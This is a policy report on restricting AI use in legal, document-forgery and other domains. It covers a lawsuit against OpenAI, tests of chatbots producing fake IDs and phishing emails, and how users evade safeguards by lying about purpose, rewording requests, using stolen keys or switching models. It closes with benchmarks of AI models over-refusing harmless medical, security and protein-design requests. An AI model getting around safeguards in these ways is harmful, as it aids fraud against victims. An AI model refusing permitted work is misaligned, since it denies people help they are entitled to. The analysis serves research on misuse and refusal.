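*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a federal case in Chicago, tests the licensing rules directly. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, she gave the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT, asked whether he had "gaslit" her, was told that he had, and fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to write 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She later used it to bring a new lawsuit. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via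 ChatGPT* reports that Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a tool that widens access to justice and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for how it trained the tool. The case was still pending on 9 October.

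Kalish notes that Illinois law lets people represent themselves but doesn't let an unlicensed friend advise them. If the court treats ChatGPT like that friend, OpenAI could lose the case. Nippon Life has made its case harder to win by suing under the older law, which was written for unlicensed individuals, instead of the 1917 law on corporations.

The case is also an odd test of a rule meant to protect clients, because the plaintiff is the client's opponent. Nippon Life's real complaint is the cost of answering all those filings. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the suit is really about a badly designed product. It considers the claims of interference and abuse of process more promising because they don't require a court to decide whether an AI can practise law. If those claims succeeded, a developer might be liable for helping with hopeless lawsuits but not for helping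 a tenant with a sound defence. But a chatbot gets only one side's account, so it may not be able to tell a hopeless case from a sound one.

### People who have no lawyer

A strict bar on AI giving tailored legal advice would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that panelists at a Stanford conference in April described state judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants without a lawyer. According to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a Google engineering manager who sued with his son over the treatment of Asian American applicants has had some early success. He calls AI a "game changer" for people like him who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

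More people are now going to federal court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases rose from a long-run average of about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to set out the facts clearly, and was nearly absent in patent and securities cases. Self-represented cases also created more work. By the second quarter of 2025, they generated 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first 180 days than the average before ChatGPT.

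AI may not be the whole cause, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that it is. Georgetown Law points out that filings had been rising since 2021, household debt was growing, and federal agencies cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025. It also disputes how stable the earlier figures were, since the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. But hardship alone doesn't explain why AI text rose from almost nothing to 18% of the sampled complaints, even allowing for an imperfect detector.

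It is less clear whether AI helps self-represented litigants get better results. Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of their cases. Georgetown Law reads the same data more favorably, because these litigants lost 6% less often and settled 3% more often than before ChatGPT, though nobody has shown that AI was the reason. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in self-representation, but no link between AI drafting and better results.

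If the extra cases are about as strong as the old ones, AI has led more people with ordinary claims to file, and most of them will lose, as self-represented people usually do. This adds to the workload of courts, which can't easily hire more judges. But some of those people have good claims that they would otherwise have abandoned, and a bar on advice would turn them away too. Courts can deal with the extra work through narrower measures, such as limiting repeat filers like Dela Torre.

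Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may give up on AI if they face large penalties and have no reliable way to check citations, so harsher sanctions could have much the same effect as a ban. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query, and the U.S. federal courts' own system charges by the page. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal in Ontario could reasonably tell a litigant in 2025 that checking a case took only "a simple search". American courts should make searching as easy before they expect a tenant fighting an eviction to check citations.

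## How can forged official notices be stopped?

A court can check the filings it receives, but a forger delivers a fake notice straight to the victim. The harm comes from the notice's false origin, even if its wording is accurate, unlike bad legal advice or a wrong answer to a voter, where the content is harmful. An eviction notice has force because a court or marshal issued it, so a landlord who copies a real one word for word and changes the names still commits fraud.

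Three problems are easy to confuse here:

- Someone forges a document, such as a court notice or an identity card.
- Someone impersonates an authority in a text message, phone call or video, often without any document.
- An agency drafts a genuine notice with AI and gets it wrong.

Proofs of origin and restrictions on models can both help against forgery and impersonation. They do little about an agency's own mistakes, because a mistaken notice really does come from the agency.

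### What the policies forbid

Anthropic bans creating, buying or selling "falsified documents", including fake IDs, licences and government documents. A separate clause bans content that falsely appears to come from a real official or election authority. A fake letter from an election office would break that clause even if every date and address were correct.

OpenAI prohibits forged notices only through a general ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which probably wouldn't cover a prop passport for a film. Anthropic has a specific clause on documents, with no explicit exception for props. OpenAI's wording seems fairer to honest users, but Anthropic's is easier to enforce, because a classifier can detect an identity card much more easily than deceit.

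Google and xAI also ban fraud, but Abrar's *We tested four AI models on fake IDs* found no public commitment from either company that its model would always refuse to produce a government ID.

### Will models produce them?

In 2026, Abrar's team at Dismislab, a research group that studies misinformation, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with sample identity cards from Bangladesh, Malaysia and Arizona. Gemini and Grok altered the cards without a warning, although Grok's versions had visible distortions. ChatGPT refused most of the changes but made some. Claude refused to produce the Malaysian and Arizona cards but partly altered the Bangladeshi one, while warning that forgery was illegal. The team didn't report a refusal rate or try the cards on a real identity check.

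A larger test had similar results. AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* reports that in June 2026 the company tried 75 times to get government IDs from 16 image models. The models refused six times (8%). Only five models produced IDs with no noticeable defects, and the other eleven made mistakes such as wrong fonts and garbled small print. No model refused every request, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*.

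AI or Not sells software for detecting AI images, so it benefits if people worry about fake IDs. It averaged fewer than five attempts per model, too few to rank the models. It reports that its detector caught every fake, but not how often the detector flags genuine IDs as fake, which a bank would need to know before relying on it.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) is more reassuring. It tested several publicly available model families and found that they imitated the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. These findings are compatible, because a fake can fool a person glancing at a screen and still fail a forensic examination. Models may also have improved since January. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, concludes that forgery that once took specialised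 editing skill is increasingly available to anyone.

An ordinary notice should be easier to forge than an ID because it has only text, a letterhead and a signature, with no chip or security printing. But there is less evidence on notices. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese press reports from April 2026 on fabricated corporate notices, including a false statement that a company had dissolved, but these reports don't measure how often models refuse to forge them.

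Reuters ran the best-known test of chatbot-written messages in 2025 with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Grok wrote a phishing email on request, while the five other chatbots mostly refused when the purpose was plain. The reporters still got several dozen emails, according to MediaPost, and sent nine of them to 108 older volunteers. The emails included fake tax threats and Medicare notices, Paubox reports. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked. The test didn't measure how much the chatbots added, because it included no emails written by people for comparison.

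### How much of the fraud uses AI?

Impersonating the government is a large and growing crime in the United States. Complaints to the FBI rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, and reported losses roughly doubled to $797 million, according to GovExec (2026). The Federal Trade Commission's figure for losses to government impersonators grew more slowly, from $789 million to about $920 million, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025*.

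Few of these victims mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 260 government-impersonation complaints that mention AI, or 0.8% of the total, with losses of $7.1 million. The share for investment scams is 6%. The true figures must be higher, because victims can't tell whether AI wrote a convincing letter, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. Still, the figures don't support the idea that AI forgeries caused most of the increase.

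Some of the most successful scams hardly need AI. The FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to texts about unpaid road tolls. A criminal can write one of these texts in a sentence or two and send it to a million phones, so a chatbot's refusal to write it would delay the scam by only a few minutes.

Fake IDs were also on sale before today's image models existed. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a website that generated at least 10,000 images of fake passports, driving licences and other IDs between 2021 and 2024. Customers used them to get past identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Abrar describes the IDs as made with AI, but the announcement doesn't mention AI.

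Some individual incidents are clearer cases of AI forgery. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* describes two men in India who allegedly altered other people's identity documents and took out more than 70 loans, worth over 10 million rupees, from online lenders that required no physical verification. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* describes a fake notice from the governor that banned bonfires, trail rides and other large outdoor gatherings. It had state seals, an invented signature and a QR code.

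Impersonators have also started to use AI-generated faces. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) reports that Singapore's police warned in October 2026 of a surge in Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers offered to recover money lost to scams. News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams* reports that investigators in Osaka suspect a "police officer" on a scam video call was an impostor whose face had been altered with AI. AI makes a difference in such calls, because a criminal could not easily have faked a live face a few years ago.

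### Why a model can't recognise a forgery

A forged notice can contain the same words as a blank template, a sample used to train staff or a court clerk's draft, so a model that refused to write anything resembling a court notice would also refuse to help the clerk.

Imitation identity documents also have legitimate uses. *IDSPACE* (2026) describes a generator of synthetic identity documents for testing verification systems. Its output has to look like a forgery to be useful, because a system that has never been exposed to good fakes may miss them.

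A ban on realistic IDs, with verified access for researchers, would cause few false refusals. Very few people need a realistic passport with a name and photograph of their choosing, and those who do can usually explain why and wait for approval. A similar ban on notices would block many legitimate requests, because millions of people write formal letters, and a landlord may lawfully send a tenant a notice in the landlord's own name. A model can reasonably refuse to write a notice when the user admits it is meant to deceive or asks for a court's seal, but it will miss more careful forgers.

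An agency's own drafts are easier to allow, because a court, for example, could write them from an approved account under the exceptions Anthropic makes for certain government customers.

### How a digital signature proves origin

Since the model can't know who will send a notice, the issuer has to supply the proof. The strongest method is a digital signature, which has nothing to do with an image of someone's handwriting. It works like this:

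1. The agency creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes.
2. A trusted organisation issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the agency.
3. The agency's software turns the notice into a short number called a hash. Changing even one letter of the notice produces a different hash.
4. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches it to the notice.
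5. The recipient's software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

In RSA, one common method, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. For a hash h, the agency calculates the signature s, and the recipient checks it:

s = hᵈ mod n

h = sᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. If n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the notice's hash is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. The recipient calculates 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the notice and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the recipient can tell that the notice was changed. Anyone could work out d from numbers this small, so real keys use an n that is hundreds of digits long. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

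A valid signature proves that someone with the agency's private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. Anyone who steals the key can produce forged notices with a valid signature.

Governments already use digital signatures on a large scale. Well over 100 countries issue passports with a chip that holds data signed by the issuing country. During the pandemic, EU countries issued more than two billion COVID certificates with a signed QR code, which worked on paper as well as on a phone. The US Government Publishing Office signs the PDFs of federal laws. Comparable figures for everyday letters and notices are much harder to find.

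Adoption matters because a forger can leave the signature out. Suppose there is one unsigned forgery for every 1,000 genuine notices.

| Genuine notices that are signed | Genuine notices left unsigned | Chance that an unsigned notice is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100 | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Even if a government signs 90% of its notices, a recipient can conclude very little from a missing signature. If it wants signatures to stop forgery, the government should therefore sign every notice of one kind, such as eviction notices, before starting on another kind. It must also tell people to expect the signature.

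### What happens when the metadata disappears

Image generators can attach a proof of origin too. The main standard, C2PA, gives a file a signed record of how it was made and edited. Wu and colleagues note that converting the file, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform that re-encodes images can remove this record. Some companies therefore add an invisible watermark to the pixels, and OpenAI uses both methods on its images. Watermarks survive more handling than the signed record, but researchers have shown that an attacker can remove them.

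Labels for AI images are now partly compulsory. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and the EU's transparency duties followed in August 2026. The EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Open-weight models remain a gap because people can run them outside any company's control. Text is another gap because a letter pasted from a chatbot into a word processor carries no such mark.

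A mark on genuine documents is more useful than a mark on AI-generated ones, because the people handling genuine documents have a reason to keep it. A forger can strip the AI mark from a fake notice and so remove the evidence against it. If a genuine notice loses the court's signature, it merely looks suspicious, and the recipient can ask for another copy.

Institutions' own procedures often discard good proof. A bank that accepts a photograph of a passport can't read the signed chip, the part that OnlyFake's customers couldn't have copied. AI or Not's audit also left out chip readings and checks against the issuer's records, so its fakes passed only the weakest kind of inspection.

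An AI mark also doesn't show whether a document is false. Wu and colleagues describe a video of an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an AI label. The authorities still detained the person who posted it, because the claim was false. Conversely, a health department might use AI to illustrate a genuine leaflet.

### Official addresses and look-up codes

Most people will never inspect a signature, so they need a simpler check, such as an official web domain. Only verified American government bodies can register an address ending in .gov, so the ending is good evidence that a site is genuine. But a missing .gov proves little as long as some public services use other endings. Florida's toll programme, SunPass, is at sunpass.com, so a driver can't dismiss a toll message just because its link ends in .com. Singapore takes a similar approach to text messages, which most of its agencies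 have sent under the single name "gov.sg" since 2024.

Another option is a look-up code, which the recipient enters on the issuer's website to find the original record. This would have helped in Brooklyn, where the police had no way to reach the marshal's office on a Saturday. The website needs to show the address and type of notice as well as confirm that the number exists. The forged Brooklyn notices had a docket number that belonged to a different building, so confirming only the number would have made them more convincing. The code should also be long and random, so that strangers can't find other people's eviction records by guessing codes.

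The recipient must also reach the website without using a link or code on the notice. A QR code on a forged notice can lead to the forger's site, where a fake look-up page will confirm that the notice is genuine. Mississippi officials told people not to scan the code on the governor's supposed advisory and to check the state's official channels instead. The FTC advises anyone who gets a toll message to contact the toll agency through a number or website they already know is real.

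That advice also works against phone and video calls, where there is no document to check. A person who hangs up on a "police officer" and calls the station's published number doesn't need to judge whether the face was real. The advice works less well when people are frightened or in a hurry, and scammers try to frighten and rush their victims. An agency can help by publicly promising never to demand payment or bank details in a call, which gives people a rule they can apply during the call.

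### Genuine notices that AI got wrong

None of these checks protects people from an agency's own errors, and a signature may make an error harder to challenge. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to write a letter that gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. The recipient enters the code, finds that the letter is genuine, and trusts the date.

AI mistakes have already reached official documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa. In Australia in 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report contained references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed the errors after the government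 had published the report.

Rules on government agencies' use of AI mostly concern decisions. A White House memo of April 2025 told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, keep it under human oversight and let affected people appeal. The memo defines high-impact AI mainly as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. Britain's 2025 AI playbook for government is broader and calls for meaningful human control at the right stages.

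A rule about decisions may not cover a letter. If a caseworker has already decided to stop someone's benefits and AI only words the letter, the AI hasn't decided anything, but a wrong deadline could still make the person miss their appeal. Anthropic's review requirement probably doesn't apply either, because it exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. OpenAI's wording suits this case better because it requires human review of automated steps that materially affect access to essential government services, which would seem to include sending such a letter.

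Waiving review when a benefit is granted, as Anthropic does, can also harm the recipient, because an agency that pays someone by mistake may later demand the money back, perhaps after the person has spent it.

A simple safeguard would be to require an official to check the name, amount, legal basis and deadline against the case file before the software could sign the letter. For standard letters, the software could also copy those details directly from the file, so that AI wrote only the explanation.

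## How do people get around domain restrictions?

A landlord whose chatbot refuses to forge an eviction notice can lie about what the notice is for, reword the request, pretend to be someone with permission, or use another developer's model. Lying about the purpose gets around a usage policy because the developer can rarely check what the notice is for. Rewording gets around a classifier because it scores only the text it receives, and a false credential gets around verified access. Switching models gets around all three because the first developer's terms, filters and identity checks don't apply to the other model.

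Sometimes nobody needs to evade anything. In Brazil, chatbots broke the electoral court's rule in answer to plain questions.

### False purposes and false credentials

Determined users have repeatedly got past both classifiers and trained refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which ran about a thousand fake accounts but posed as a tool against disinformation. Claude refused several of the operator's requests, including one that it identified as political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording with Claude and kept building the platform until Anthropic removed the account.

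There is less evidence on false credentials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as law firms offering to recover money lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar membership card and fake attorney registration records. These were meant to fool victims, not a developer, but the same card could get someone into a verified-access programme for lawyers if it accepted a photograph as proof. Checking the licence with the bar would expose an invented lawyer, but wouldn't be enough to catch someone using a real lawyer's name, as these scammers also did.

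Access restrictions have worked in at least one case. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. This is mildly encouraging, but a company's report would be less likely to include an impostor who succeeded.

### Stolen accounts and resellers

Some people avoid the checks by using someone else's account. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The requests seemed to come from the keys' owners. Account history can make a classifier's flag more reliable, but here the history was that of an innocent customer, who could have been blamed for the attacks.

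Resellers cause a similar problem without theft. If a thousand people reach a model through one company's account, the developer may not be able to tell which of them sent a request, or stop a banned user from coming back. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already barred customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required its prior approval for any platform that gives other people direct access to its models, but not for an ordinary app with an OpenAI model inside it. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and the use of another account to get round a ban.

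These rules should work on businesses that want to keep their access, but a fraudulent reseller has little reason to follow them. Buying from one is also risky. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to "Claude", but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

### Why open-weight licences are hard to enforce

A person who downloads an open-weight model needs no account. The developer can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but Klyman identifies three obstacles to enforcing it.

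The developer usually can't monitor how people use the model. People run it on their own computers or rent it from another company, so the developer never receives their requests and has no account to suspend.

The legal basis of these licences is also uncertain. They are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. If it doesn't, a user who ignores the conditions may not be infringing copyright.

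The third obstacle is that a licence's restrictions may be hard to enforce once someone passes the model on. Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids unreviewed legal advice, a start-up adapts it for housing questions, and a letting agency installs the start-up's version. According to legal research that Klyman cites, the start-up has no duty to enforce the conditions against the agency, and the developer can't sue the agency for breaking them. Such chains are common. For example, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs initially built their models on Meta's Llama.

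A user who dislikes a licence's restrictions can often switch to a model whose licence doesn't restrict use. In 2024 Klyman listed several such models, including Mistral's Mixtral, xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Alibaba's Qwen-VL had no acceptable use policy either, but its licence did restrict companies with more than 100 million users, apparently to protect Alibaba's business rather than the public.

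Klyman still expects most people to comply, partly because most users never wanted prohibited content. This is probably true, but those users would have avoided it without a licence. It is harder to know how many people want a forbidden output and give up because the licence forbids it.

### How easy is it to find another model?

A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that substitutes for restricted models are readily available. It also found that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

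*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation's main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. An Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A start-up could likewise run a tenant-advice chatbot on an open-weight model without a commercial agreement with its developer.

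The companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. There is no evidence here that they were evading a usage policy, but switching models to save money can have the same effect. A start-up that moves its tenant-advice chatbot from an OpenAI model to an open-weight one is no longer bound by OpenAI's requirement to involve a licensed professional, and may not notice the change. Laws on practising without a licence would still apply.

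The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least make such switches easier to trace. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Neither measure would affect a person running a model at home.

The effect of a restriction also depends on how capable a model the user needs. In hacking, the best restricted models can be well ahead of anything available for download, but the lead may not last. The committees cite an American developer's report from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.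 They are arguing for limits on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but even a cost several times higher wouldn't stop an organised group.

Forging an eviction notice takes far less skill than carrying out an advanced cyberattack. Almost any recent model can write a page of formal prose, and a patient forger could copy a real notice in a word processor. Displacement, where people blocked by one model switch to another tool, is therefore likely to be higher for forged notices and campaign leaflets than for advanced cyberattacks.

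### What developers' misuse reports show

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe many users who came back after a ban or used several models.

A probably Russian influence operation returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had disrupted it. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of a political party. Anthropic banned the accounts and expects the people behind them to try again. Anthropic found another operation, which mass-produced political tweets in Kenya, after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in another case, OpenAI and Anthropic separately caught the same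 group.

Operators can use several models for reasons other than displacement, though. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for a video model. The Bangladeshi operator probably sent image descriptions to other models because Claude doesn't generate images. Both may have chosen each model for what it does best, as many honest users do. The Kenyan operator may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's enforcement, or may have used both companies' models from the start.

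OpenAI's February 2026 report describes the clearest case of displacement. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online.

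It isn't known what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the organisation's own computers, but also described hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. The campaign seems to have achieved very little. The most popular meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the user complained that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, though the platforms' removals may have helped to limit it.

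OpenAI learned that the user had taken the work elsewhere only because they came back to have the report polished. If they had used another model for that, the October refusal would have looked like a success.

Developers' misuse reports are a limited guide to how well restrictions work, because they count only the misuse that a developer caught and chose to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, which probably means that persistent and skilled users are overrepresented. The reports leave out people who gave up after one refusal and people who switched to a model on their own computer and never returned. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it is only one part of the world of AI, and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that cover more of it. Even together, the three companies' reports can't include what people do with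 models on their own machines.

### Casual and committed users

A small obstacle may stop someone who is only mildly interested in breaking a rule. An angry tenant who asks for a fake letter from the landlord's bank might give up when the chatbot refuses, but a group that makes its living from fraud will expect refusals and work around them.

The difference between casual and committed users matters because a restriction can stop most attempts at misuse while preventing little of the harm. In this example, with invented numbers, a restriction blocks 1,000 attempts, and each completed attempt by a committed user does 50 times as much harm as one by a casual user.

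| | Casual users | Committed users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that go ahead anyway | 180 (20%) | 95 (95%) | 275 (27.5%) |
| Harm if nothing were blocked | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Harm that happens anyway | 180 | 4,750 | 4,930 (84%) |

Displacement is 27.5% by number of attempts but 84% by harm. The share of attempts may be a fair guide for forged eviction notices, since each does roughly the same damage, but the share of harm is more relevant to influence operations and organised fraud. The example also assumes the substitute works as well as the blocked model. If it is slower or writes worse Japanese, the restriction prevents more harm than the table shows.

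Nobody seems to have measured how many people a refusal deters. Anthropic's 2026 report has some suggestive evidence: only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case concerned copying the model's abilities. Anthropic points out that these models have strong safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. But Fable launched in June, so it was available for less than three months of the period the report covers. Some operators may also have preferred Anthropic's older models because they had fewer safeguards, in which case the misuse shifted to other models from the same company.

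Developers could publish better evidence from their own records, such as how many users stop after a refusal, how many reword the request, and how many open a new account. The number who stop would be useful as an upper limit on deterrence, since some of those users may have gone elsewhere.

### What a study of displacement would need

To estimate displacement, researchers have to find out what people do after being blocked, including on other companies' models. The simplest way is an experiment in which paid volunteers try to complete a harmless stand-in for misuse, such as producing a convincing notice from an invented court. Researchers could randomly give them either an unrestricted chatbot or one that tries to refuse the task, and let both groups use any other tool they liked, as the control group could in Bean and colleagues' medical study.

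Let u be the share of the unrestricted group that completes the task, r the share of the restricted group that does, and m the share of the restricted group whose requests get through anyway. If those people do as well as the unrestricted group, displacement is

d = (r/u − m) ÷ (1 − m)

For example, if 80% of the unrestricted group and 60% of the restricted group finish, and the restriction misses 20% of requests, then d is about 69%. Without correcting for the misses, d would appear to be 75%, because some people who never needed a substitute would be counted as displaced.

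Paid volunteers resemble casual users more than professional criminals, and they have nothing to fear from the police. To study committed users, researchers would need developers to match banned accounts across companies. The Kenyan tip suggests this is possible, though doing so raises privacy concerns. Researchers would also need to count the harm itself, such as forged notices reported to courts. If a developer introduced a restriction in some countries before others, researchers could compare how the number of forgeries changed in each. The comparison would still miss forgeries that victims never report, and it would need enough reported cases to distinguish a real fall from chance.

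Researchers also can't rely on blocked requests alone, because some people never try a restricted model. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker started with that tool, American developers never received a request they could have refused.

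## What do domain restrictions cost legitimate users?

Restrictions also block legitimate requests. In recent tests, models refused almost no ordinary medical questions, but some refused most harmless requests about protein design. Developers have loosened some classifiers and made refusals more useful by offering partial answers. Much less is known about what happens to users who are still refused.

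### How researchers measure false refusals

Testing for false refusals requires harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?" For medicine, *CLINIC* (2025) generates safe questions with alarming words, such as ones about killing cancer cells or using opioids in palliative care. Researchers put the requests to a model, then use a person, another model or a phrase-matching program to identify the refusals.

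The first benchmark dedicated to unnecessary refusals, XSTest, used 250 hand-written prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). *OR-Bench* (2024) had 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. It also included 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In OR-Bench, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no such relationship across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Making a single classifier stricter still means refusing more harmless requests, but some developers have evidently separated harmful from harmless requests better than others, and a model that separates them badly can be improved without making it less safe.

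These rates are for difficult cases, so they are much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic's classifiers flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in the month-long trial described earlier, but most of that traffic had nothing to do with weapons. With a 30% rate on a benchmark, people whose work resembles misuse will get refusals often, while most other users may never get one.

### Health and law

Outright refusals of medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. The false evidence often misled the models. For this kind of question, wrong answers seem a bigger problem than false refusals.

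Models are more cautious when they control a machine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A robot can physically injure a patient, so these figures probably don't apply to a patient's typed questions.

The closest evidence for law is Escher and colleagues' finding that chatbots often give legal advice. This doesn't give a refusal rate, because the answers without advice may still have contained useful general information.

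### Security and biology

Security is a harder case because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts collected from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems (closing weak points before an attacker finds them). The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

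The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the prompts that had it, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement seems to have caused some of the refusals. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined such a statement with words like "exploit", but judging by their percentages, there were only about ten of these prompts.

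When a model can't check a user's claim to have permission, there is good reason to distrust the claim, but ignoring it is enough. Treating the claim as a sign of guilt penalises users for explaining themselves.

The highest recent rates come from biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions. One version involved a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. They also wrote 15 requests that openly sought to make something more harmful. They tested 19 models in May 2026, and other models judged most of the answers.

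| Model | Harmless version refused | Riskiest version refused | Openly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

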